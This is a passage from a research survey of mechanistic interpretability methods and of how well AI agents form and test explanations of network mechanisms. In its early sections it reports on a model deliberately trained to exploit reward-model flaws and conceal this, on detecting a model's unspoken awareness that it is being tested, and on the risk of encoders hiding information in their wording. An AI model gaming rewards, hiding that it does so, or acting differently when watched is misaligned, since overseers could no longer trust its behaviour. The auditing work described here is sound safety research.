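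NLAs also helped researchers investigate a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions referred to that language long before the model wrote in it, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers came up with a possible cause themselves. They guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

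### Why a useful description may be false

A description can help the reconstructor without being true. The NLA for Opus 4.6 described one passage about Korean history as mentioning a chronicle called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", but it did not. The name still conveys the subject and period, so the reconstructor can use it to get close to the right vector. When the team deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most on average, but deleting false claims on the right subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

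The two halves could also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss. The team tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so there is little sign of a code so far, although the team thinks one would probably develop with enough training.

Another possibility is that the verbaliser, being a language model, infers more than the activation contains. Readers can check its claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for its claims about what the model is computing, which are the claims people most want. The team trusts general themes over details and gives more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Both rules of thumb work for claims about the text, but nobody has shown that they work for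 claims about the model's computation.

Sometimes researchers can test a whole set of descriptions indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs detect a model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested. They marked a transcript as positive if the description at any of 50 random tokens referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were positive, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were positive, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. This is decent evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the rate is not the probability that a model recognises a test.

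### Using the descriptions in an audit

The same team gave NLAs to an auditing agent, a language model that questions another model, examines its activations and reports what is wrong with it. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 such flaws, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Later training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the target knew about these flaws as a documented phenomenon.

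Agents with an NLA sometimes managed this without any access to the target's training data. Noqta (2026), a website that covered the release, reports that they succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the alternatives. SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA's descriptions sometimes stated that idea explicitly.

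That is a clear improvement, but most audits still failed, and the set-up gave the NLA some advantage. The team trained it at a layer where earlier researchers had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned particular quirks but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown problem would not know which layer to use and might have to train several NLAs, which takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors. Generating the descriptions is also slow, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation. The team considers it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

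When agents could search the text containing the invented study but no later training data, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

### Asking an activation a question

Activation oracles, introduced in December 2025, are language models that take an activation and answer a question about it, such as what language the text is in. They learn from examples with known answers, often stated in the original prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbaliser into an oracle by training it on such examples. It did better than an oracle with no earlier training in reading activations, but a simpler preparation, training the model to reproduce the text just before an activation, often worked as well and took less compute.

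An oracle requires more from the researcher than an NLA does, because someone has to think of the question. In the case of the Russian answers, a researcher would probably have had no reason to ask whether the model represented the user as Russian. The wording of a question can also lead the oracle toward a particular answer. Small changes in wording moved the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction. The oracles could also give wrong answers confidently. When a user had asked how to get past an electronic lock, one oracle explained the assistant's answer with an invented story about memorable brand names.

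### The Jacobian lens

A simpler kind of readout gives a list of words and no explanation. The oldest version, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and converts it to token scores as if it were the final layer. This works in late layers but gets worse further back, where the network represents things differently. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) adds a correction for that difference. For each layer $\ell$, a program computes

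$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

which is how much a small change in the stream at position $t$ changes the final stream at the same position or a later one, $t'$, averaged over positions and a thousand prompts. The readout of an activation is then

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ converts vectors into logits, as before. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across many contexts.

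In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" at some middle layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither number appeared in the output.

They also tested whether the directions have the effects their words suggest. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the lens direction for the model's choice, such as soccer, with the direction for another item, such as rugby, the new item was among the five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then split each concept's full representation into the part that a few lens directions could express and the rest. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. The lens therefore identifies the part of the activation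 that matters for the model's answer but leaves most of the activation undescribed.

The calculation needs only a model and some ordinary text, and it involves no judgement. Unlike an NLA, the lens can't produce a fabricated explanation, but it can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. *R-lens* changes how the program computes the derivatives, which gives clearer words in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, build on this with the J++ lens. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. They also filter out spurious tokens. The result is still a single matrix per layer, and in their preliminary tests it revealed the intermediate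 steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic had requested, reports that a coding agent given the paper reproduced the method fairly well. The reviewer's team also confirmed several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts. But *J-Lens*, an attempt to replicate the work on GPT-2, found that the plain logit lens did better than the method at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Perhaps the method needs a larger model. That would make it harder to check, because GPT-2 small has some of the best-understood circuits to compare it against.

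The review recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. It also notes that the lens finds the variables in a computation but reveals little about how the model computes them.

In the reviewer's own follow-up, for example, the lens for Qwen often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences. The program produced these tokens automatically. The researchers noticed that they tended to appear where the genre or context was unclear, and conjectured that they marked a step where the model works out how to read the sentence. When the researchers wrote ambiguous prompts and pushed the activations away from those tokens, the model became worse at recognising the context. They call the result preliminary because such a push can also simply damage the model.

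## Forming and testing a hypothesis about the mechanism

People came up with the conjecture about those Chinese tokens, and proposing a mechanism is the step that researchers most often say needs insight. A network small enough to explain almost completely provides a good example.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. They trained the transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too, so it must have learned a general method.

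A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network turns each number into an angle instead, so that adding numbers means rotating around a circle. A full turn leads back to the start, which takes care of the wrapping. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, gives the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
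2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the two angles' sum. If $\alpha$ stands for $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for $w_k b$, the rules they follow are

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights use a third identity to compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, and add up the results for several values of $k$.

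A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. This happens when $c$ is the right answer, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 is 112/113 of a turn from the right one, so its cosine is 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If you add all five cosines with equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one scores about 1.4.

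### How the team found the algorithm

The network's internal values rose and fell in regular waves, which gave the researchers a clue to the mechanism. They saw a repeating pattern when they plotted one head's attention for every combination of $a$ and $b$, and they saw the same in the MLP neurons. The paper credits Tom Lieberum with finding this periodicity. A Fourier transform was a natural tool to try next because it splits a wave into its frequencies. In the embedding matrix, it showed that only six of 56 possible frequencies had any significant strength, and the later parts of the network used five of those six.

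Nanda then worked out from the weights what the waves were for. The weights leading from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Along one of the two directions for frequency 14, the neurons' activations came to

$$44.6\cos\alpha\cos\beta - 43.6\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

which is very nearly a multiple of the first identity. The team also removed frequencies from the logits. Removing any of the five made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss (the measure of error used in training) by 70%. This is strong evidence, because the researchers had specified exactly which parts of the output should matter and which should be noise.

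A list of important components would have revealed very little of this, because the network has only one attention layer and one MLP layer and needs both. Listing neurons wouldn't have helped much either, since 433 of the 512 each mostly follow one of the five frequencies. Patching a neuron can show that it matters for a particular pair of inputs, but the wave appears only when someone compares the neuron's activations across many inputs. A researcher still has to think of describing those activations with sines and cosines.

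Now that people have had this idea, a program can look for the same frequencies in other networks, much as the induction-head detector looks for a known kind of head. But finding them doesn't show how a network uses them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how later researchers changed the training settings and got networks that seemed to add by a qualitatively different mechanism. It proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers all of them. Nanda and colleagues said that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models would probably require automation.

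### Two explanations of the same network

Insight can also mislead. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tried to extend the result from modular addition to other groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members, in which every member has an inverse that undoes it. Their main example was the group of 120 rearrangements of five items, where combining two rearrangements means doing one and then the other.

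Mathematicians can represent each shuffle $a$ as a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the shuffles. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace of the product is largest when the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, as they do for the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

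The evidence seemed to support the hypothesis. Two families of such matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and removing the remaining variation did no harm. The embeddings could have spanned 120 independent directions but spanned only 17, the number these two families require.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, apart from a simple case that tracks whether a shuffle is even or odd. They spent time "staring at the weights and activations" until a histogram showed that the input to one neuron took only a few distinct values. The shuffles that shared a value formed a coset, which is a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group) shifted by a fixed shuffle. For example, all the shuffles that put item 5 in place 1 form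 a coset.

A program did the rest of the matching. With only 156 subgroups, it could test each one against every neuron, and more than 99% of the neurons fitted at least one subgroup to some extent. This exhaustive search became possible only after someone had noticed the pattern.

They propose that each neuron tests a simple fact about the combined shuffle. The neuron in the table tests whether item 5 ends up in place 1. It adds one number that depends on where the first shuffle puts item 5 and another that depends on which place the second shuffle moves to place 1.

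| Place | Added if the first shuffle puts item 5 here | Added if the second shuffle moves the item here to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If the two places match, the numbers cancel and item 5 ends up in place 1; otherwise, the total is positive or negative. The network then applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so the neuron is active only when the total is positive. If the neuron is active, item 5 did not end up in place 1. There are 25 combinations of item and place, and knowing which ones hold is enough to identify the shuffle.

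Stander and colleagues tested this by intervening on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers lowered accuracy to 0%, and reversing both left it at 100%, as the explanation predicts. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which makes a neuron respond to negative totals as well as positive ones. The loss fell to a tiny fraction of its original value, a result the matrix explanation gives no reason to expect.

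They could also account for most of the earlier evidence. A network that counts the cosets two shuffles share will produce logits that correlate with the trace formula, even if it never multiplies a matrix.

### What decided between them

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had described real properties of single neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not said how ReLU could multiply matrices. The coset explanation was compatible with many sets of weights, including some that would not solve the task.

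Wu and colleagues found more structure in the weights. The matrices in the original explanation rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves, just as the shuffles rearrange five items. In the main case there are five vectors, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. The contributions from all the pairs add up to a logit for each answer that depends only on how that answer differs from the right one.

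They judged the explanations by whether each could help prove that a network is accurate. Testing all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, so a good explanation should provide a shortcut. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry, checking one input is enough to find how far the right answer's logit is above every other in this network. The program then calculates a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. On any input where the right answer's lead is greater than that limit, the real network must also be right.

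They ran this on 100 networks. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to test every input. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy for all 100. They could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either.

The new explanation also accounts for why networks learned one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. Wu and colleagues showed that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first family and 100 for the second.

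The new explanation may still be incomplete. It gave no useful guarantee for about half of the networks, and in many of those the team could see that the weights didn't fit it. A guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because people have to translate an informal idea into a proof and may do it badly. But the interventions could not have settled the dispute, because when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not be using the coset method, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

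*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies the same task through the mathematics of training. It aims to prove what networks will learn, without inspecting trained networks.

### Testing a hypothesis automatically

Wu and colleagues designed their proof program for one task. Other researchers have developed general tests that a program can run on any hypothesis written in the right form.

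In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed one such test in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. A researcher writes down the steps of a supposed computation and which part of the network carries out each. A program then replaces each part's activation with one from a different input, chosen at random from those for which, under the hypothesis, that step would give the same result. Any part that supposedly doesn't matter gets its activation from a completely random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

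Suppose someone claims that the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit pass on only the position of the repeated name. The program could then take their outputs from any sentence where the repeated name first stood in the same position, whatever the name was. Since these heads also pass on the name's identity, some of the replacements would carry the wrong name and performance should fall. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

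$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

For example, if the loss is 5 for random performance, 1 for the full model and 2 after the replacements, the score is 75%. A high score alone doesn't make a hypothesis useful. The hypothesis that every part of the network depends on every detail of the input is useless, but it would score 100% because the program would have nothing to replace.

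A related approach, causal abstraction, underlies MIB's second track. It compares the effect of changing a variable in a proposed algorithm with the effect of changing the corresponding part of the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first computes the sum of the first two. A researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copies the activation thought to hold that sum from the second run into the first. If the proposal is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps in which the network gives the expected output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

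To run this test, one has to know where the network stores the variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search to find the place automatically. It learns a rotation $R$ of the activation space that puts the variable into a few coordinates, which a mask $M$ selects. The intervention is then

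$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(I - M)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + M\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

which takes the selected coordinates from the source run and the others from the base run. Training adjusts $R$ by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible.

In the original version, people had to find out how many coordinates the variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) had the program learn this number as well, and applied the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model than those in the first experiments. People still supplied the variables, which Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls a clear limitation because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the model's actual structure.

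They may also find a structure that is only partly right. In the original experiments, one network judged whether one word entails another, as "puppy" entails "dog". The search found a representation that perfectly matched a variable recording whether the entailment holds, but the researchers could break it down further into separate representations of the words themselves. The perfect score hadn't ruled out a more detailed account, and a researcher had to think of looking for one.

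Swapping part of an activation may also create a combination that the network never produces by itself. If the network responds to such a combination as predicted, that is weaker evidence about what it does normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this problem.

### Flexible tests accept almost anything

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which is a linear map, so it can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. Nonlinear maps could find such variables, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm.

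This happens because a flexible map can do the computation itself. If a layer's activations still distinguish every input, they contain enough information to compute any variable in the algorithm. The map can calculate that variable, change it, and convert the result back into an activation that leads to the required output, even if the network never used the variable.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this is a practical problem too. They used flexible maps to align an algorithm for IOI with randomly initialized language models, and got an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They also found alignments for the smallest Pythia models, which had been trained but could not do the task. So a perfect score on this test doesn't show that a network carries out the algorithm.

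This is a serious obstacle to automatic search. If a program generated thousands of candidate algorithms and kept those that aligned with the network, it could keep every one when the maps were very flexible. Restricting the program to linear maps avoids this, but then the result depends on the assumption that networks encode variables linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

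Comparing trained and untrained networks might help. In their experiments, as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that training made the variables easier to read. A search program could therefore also run every test on an untrained network and discount any algorithm that fits both networks equally well. This would catch some false matches, but it wouldn't generate the candidate algorithms.

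### Casper's argument about program synthesis

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability consists of generating hypotheses and testing them, and that generating them is the bottleneck. Casper thinks methods such as causal scrubbing may make the testing manageable. Generating a hypothesis means writing a program that explains the network. Doing this from the network's inputs and outputs is program synthesis, the long-studied problem of getting a computer to write a program that meets a given specification. Working from the weights instead resembles translating between programming languages.

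According to Casper, program synthesis generally fails to scale to large problems, and even translation between Python and Java is only partly automatic. Both languages are discrete and readable by people, whereas a network's weights are neither. Casper accepts that Nanda and colleagues left little room for doubt about modular addition, but objects that researchers had chosen tasks for which a person can easily write a program, while people use neural networks for tasks where nobody can. Casper therefore thought that automating hypothesis generation was the only kind of mechanistic interpretability the AI safety community should prioritise.

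Some researchers replied that theories of toy problems have often helped scientists with real ones. They also argued that full automation is too high a bar, and that it would be enough for human effort to grow much more slowly than the network. Part of Casper's evidence is also outdated, because the example of language models struggling to translate code came from 2020 and they have become far better at programming since then.

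The modular addition case supports Casper's conclusion but also shows a gap in the argument. One line of code, `(a + b) % 113`, performs the task. A synthesis program given only the inputs and outputs would probably find that line and stop. The line would match the network's behaviour perfectly but wouldn't show that the network uses sines and cosines. A program that explains a network therefore has to account for its internal states as well as its answers, because the mechanism may be complicated even when the task is trivial.

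### Extracting programs from small networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for some very small networks. Their system, MIPS, uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state after each:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the current item, $h_i$ the hidden state and $y_i$ the output. MIPS works as follows:

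1. It trains networks of many sizes and looks for the smallest that does the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the weights, using changes of coordinates that leave the network's behaviour the same.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and tries to read each cluster as a set of whole numbers or bits.
4. It records how these values change at each step, searches for the simplest formulas that fit, and writes them out as a Python program.

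If the hidden states lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, MIPS can rewrite them as 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 with 0.2 added, because the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5. In a network that adds binary numbers, it found four clusters, which represented two bits, the output and the carry. The resulting program used the standard method of adding column by column, although nobody had programmed carrying into MIPS.

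MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only example inputs and outputs, solved 30 and failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. This comparison is weak evidence about current language models, but MIPS's 32 successes show that a fixed algorithm can sometimes find a mechanism without human insight.

MIPS can do this because its designers had already decided what a mechanism looks like. It assumes that the network moves between a limited number of distinct states, which represent bits or whole numbers. It failed when a network used continuous values to keep track of something, as in tasks that involve finding which number has appeared most often. Noise could also keep it from finding a formula. A single wrong entry in the record of how the states change could be enough, even where a person could still have seen the pattern.

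MIPS also did poorly on modular addition, solving running totals modulo 3 but none of the versions from modulo 4 to modulo 8. To read clusters as bits, it tries every possible assignment, which quickly becomes impractical because there are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

The set-up was also favourable because Michaud and colleagues trained the networks themselves, made them as small as possible, and dropped any task that the networks could not learn perfectly. Someone who wants to explain an existing language model can do none of this. The benchmark also counted a program as correct if it gave the right answers, which doesn't prove that the program works the same way as the network.

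Michaud and colleagues left transformers and larger networks to future work, and nobody seems to have extended MIPS that far. The closest work, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), instead uses a language model to write many candidate programs for where attention heads attend, then selects the program that fits each head best. Because the programs run as code, they can replace the heads' own attention patterns in the model. The paper reports replacing a substantial fraction of these patterns, even in state-of-the-art models, without changing the models' behaviour much.

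This partly does what Casper asked for, because the language model supplies the hypotheses and an automatic test discards the bad ones. Replacing part of a working model is also a stricter test than a flexible alignment, because the program has to produce the attention pattern without using the original head. But an attention pattern is only part of a mechanism, so a short program could correctly predict where the S-inhibition heads attend without showing what they pass on.

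## How well AI agents form and test explanations

An interpretability agent proposes explanations, designs its own tests for them instead of relying on a fixed test, and interprets the results. The approach goes back to MAIA (the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024. MAIA generated and edited images to find out what individual neurons in vision models responded to. Researchers have since built similar agents for language models and begun to measure how often the agents' explanations are right.

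### Circuits with known answers

To grade an explanation, you need to know the right answer, and you usually don't for a network that learned its own method. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, by using 84 small transformers that carry out known programs, such as counting, sorting or spotting spam keywords. Software compiles each program into a transformer, and further training makes the weights more like those of an ordinary network while keeping each step of the program in the same component. They traced 163 components back to the programs and wrote down what each one does.

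One of the transformers computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "c, x, a", it should output 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The first MLP layer marks each x, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks over the positions so far.

Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives the components that matter and some examples of inputs and outputs, so it doesn't have to do any localisation. It takes each component through three steps:

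1. It writes and runs code to examine the component's activations or attention, and summarises what it observes.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It designs an intervention, such as activation patching, runs it, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis.

If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, for up to three rounds. It then gives each component one of five role labels, such as "indicator" or "aggregator", describes the role in words, and says what task the whole circuit performs.

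| Model running HyVE | Role labels right | Description quality | Tasks right | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role labels are the easiest part. Of the 163 components, 72 have the label "mapper", so an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. Two language models graded each description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. These grades agreed well with human raters' grades.

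The descriptions are harder because an agent can get the gist right but the mechanism wrong. One description, which received half credit, correctly said that the averaging head computes the running fraction of x's but wrongly said that it attends mostly to the x's. The head attends equally to every position so far. If it attended only to the x's, it would average only positive marks and couldn't compute the fraction.

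### Where HyVE went wrong

One of the researchers took a sample of 17 components and checked whether the agents' hypotheses followed from their observations. With Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4, 16 of the 17 followed fully. With Qwen, only seven did, and the rest added details that the observations didn't support.

The agents did less well at testing. Human raters scored each test plan from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that the experiment would support or refute the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41 and Claude 1.24, though these scores are rough because the raters often disagreed. Almost half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run, so many of its good plans produced no evidence. Most of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape, and better software tools could probably prevent many of them.

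Incomplete plans are a more serious problem. To test a hypothesis about the averaging head, one agent planned to replace the head's output with an average and measure how much the network's output changed. This would show that the head matters, but not whether it attends to every position or mostly to the x's. In effect, the agent planned to repeat the localisation step and treat the result as a test of its explanation.

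Khan and colleagues conclude that proposing hypotheses may not be the main bottleneck by itself. Their evidence is weaker than it first looks, because a hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be wrong. When they ran HyVE without the validation step, so that the first hypothesis went straight into the final explanation, description quality fell by only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the model. Most of the final quality therefore came from the first hypothesis, and the tests corrected few wrong hypotheses. Better tests would have exposed more errors, but the agent would still have needed a better hypothesis to replace each wrong one.

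HyVE's prescribed steps made the agent examine the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, running the same Claude model without those steps. It identified just as many tasks correctly but intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 cases it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Naming the task correctly is therefore poor evidence that an agent has understood the circuit.

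Agents that investigate larger models may also not need to examine the models' internals. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles have not clearly improved interpretability agents, which can rely on a model's behaviour alone, although natural language autoencoders did help in the audits of Claude Haiku 3.5.

### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

The circuits in AgenticInterpBench average about two components each. Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers, A + B + C, which Meta's Llama-3-8B had learned in ordinary training. Other researchers had already located the circuit. Khan and colleagues selected ten components and worked out by hand what each does.

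Five of the ten components are attention heads that carry the numbers to the last token, and one is an MLP layer that contributes to the arithmetic. The other four look relevant but are not needed. For example, when the output of one MLP layer is converted into token scores, the right answer is in the top five 57% of the time, but disabling that layer lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE described eight of ten components correctly and two partly correctly. With GPT-5.4, it got six right, three partly right and one wrong. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it got only one right and seven wrong, because it often treated a component whose output pointed to the answer as helping to produce it. Gemini had written the best descriptions on the small circuits, so success on small circuits may not carry over to real models, though ten components are too few to be sure.

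Claude did its best work after one of its predictions failed. It saw that a head in layer 16 attends to C and proposed that this head is the main carrier of C, but disabling the head had no effect on accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head is a backup and tested this by disabling it along with the two stronger heads that carry C. Accuracy fell considerably. In the researchers' own measurements, disabling the backup after the other two lowered accuracy from 41% to 12%.

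Wang and colleagues had found the backup heads in the IOI circuit in much the same way, by disabling all the name movers at once, but here an agent thought of the experiment. Backup heads were well known by then, so Claude was applying an existing idea to a new circuit, as human researchers often do. Claude is unlikely to have simply remembered the answer, because Khan and colleagues chose a circuit published after the models' training data ended. They also left IOI out of their benchmark because agents might recall the published roles.

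HyVE is also cheap. On the small circuits it cost between $0.40 (Gemini) and $1.76 (Claude) per circuit in fees.

### Searching a dictionary for a concept

HyVE begins with a list of components, whereas *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the relevant part of a model themselves. Each agent is given a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and searches a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best represents it. The model studied is Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, because three concepts appear at two layers.

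The agent writes its own texts and sends them to a program, which returns either the most active features or the activations of any features the agent names. It can repeat this any number of times within an hour. The task is mostly localisation, but it also takes some hypothesis testing, because a feature that is active on a Portuguese passage might represent the language, the topic of Brazil or a few particular words.

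Tan and colleagues compared each choice with a reference feature that experts had selected, using three scores. The first measures how prominent the feature is:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

A program ranks all features in the dictionary by their activity on texts that express the concept. The submitted feature's average rank is $r_f$, and the expert feature's is $r_{\text{exp}}$. A score of 100 means the two features are equally prominent.

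The second score measures selectivity, or how well the feature separates texts with the concept from texts without it:

$$\text{Selectivity} = 100 \times \max(0,\; 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

AUROC is the probability that the feature activates more on a randomly chosen text with the concept than on a randomly chosen control text. A score of 100 means perfect separation, and 0 means no better than chance. The controls include near misses, such as English texts about Portuguese.

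For the third score, a program adds the feature's direction to the model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions. GPT-4o then rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in the answers:

$$\text{Steering} = 25 \times \max(0,\; t_{\text{feature}} - t_{\text{control}})$$

Here $t_{\text{feature}}$ is the average rating with the feature added. GPT-4o also rates answers given with no intervention and answers given with a random direction of the same size added. $t_{\text{control}}$ is the higher of these two sets' average ratings. Multiplying by 25 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall score is the average of the three.

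In one investigation, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that responded to Portuguese and to almost nothing else. The feature responded weakly, so hundreds of other features were more active. Its average position was 642.6, compared with 13 for the expert feature, which gave it a Rank score of only 4.0. But it separated the texts perfectly, and its steering score of 88.8 was slightly better than the expert feature's 85.0.

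Across all 20 tasks, and three runs of each, the ten agents scored as follows:

| Agent | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 | 62.6 |
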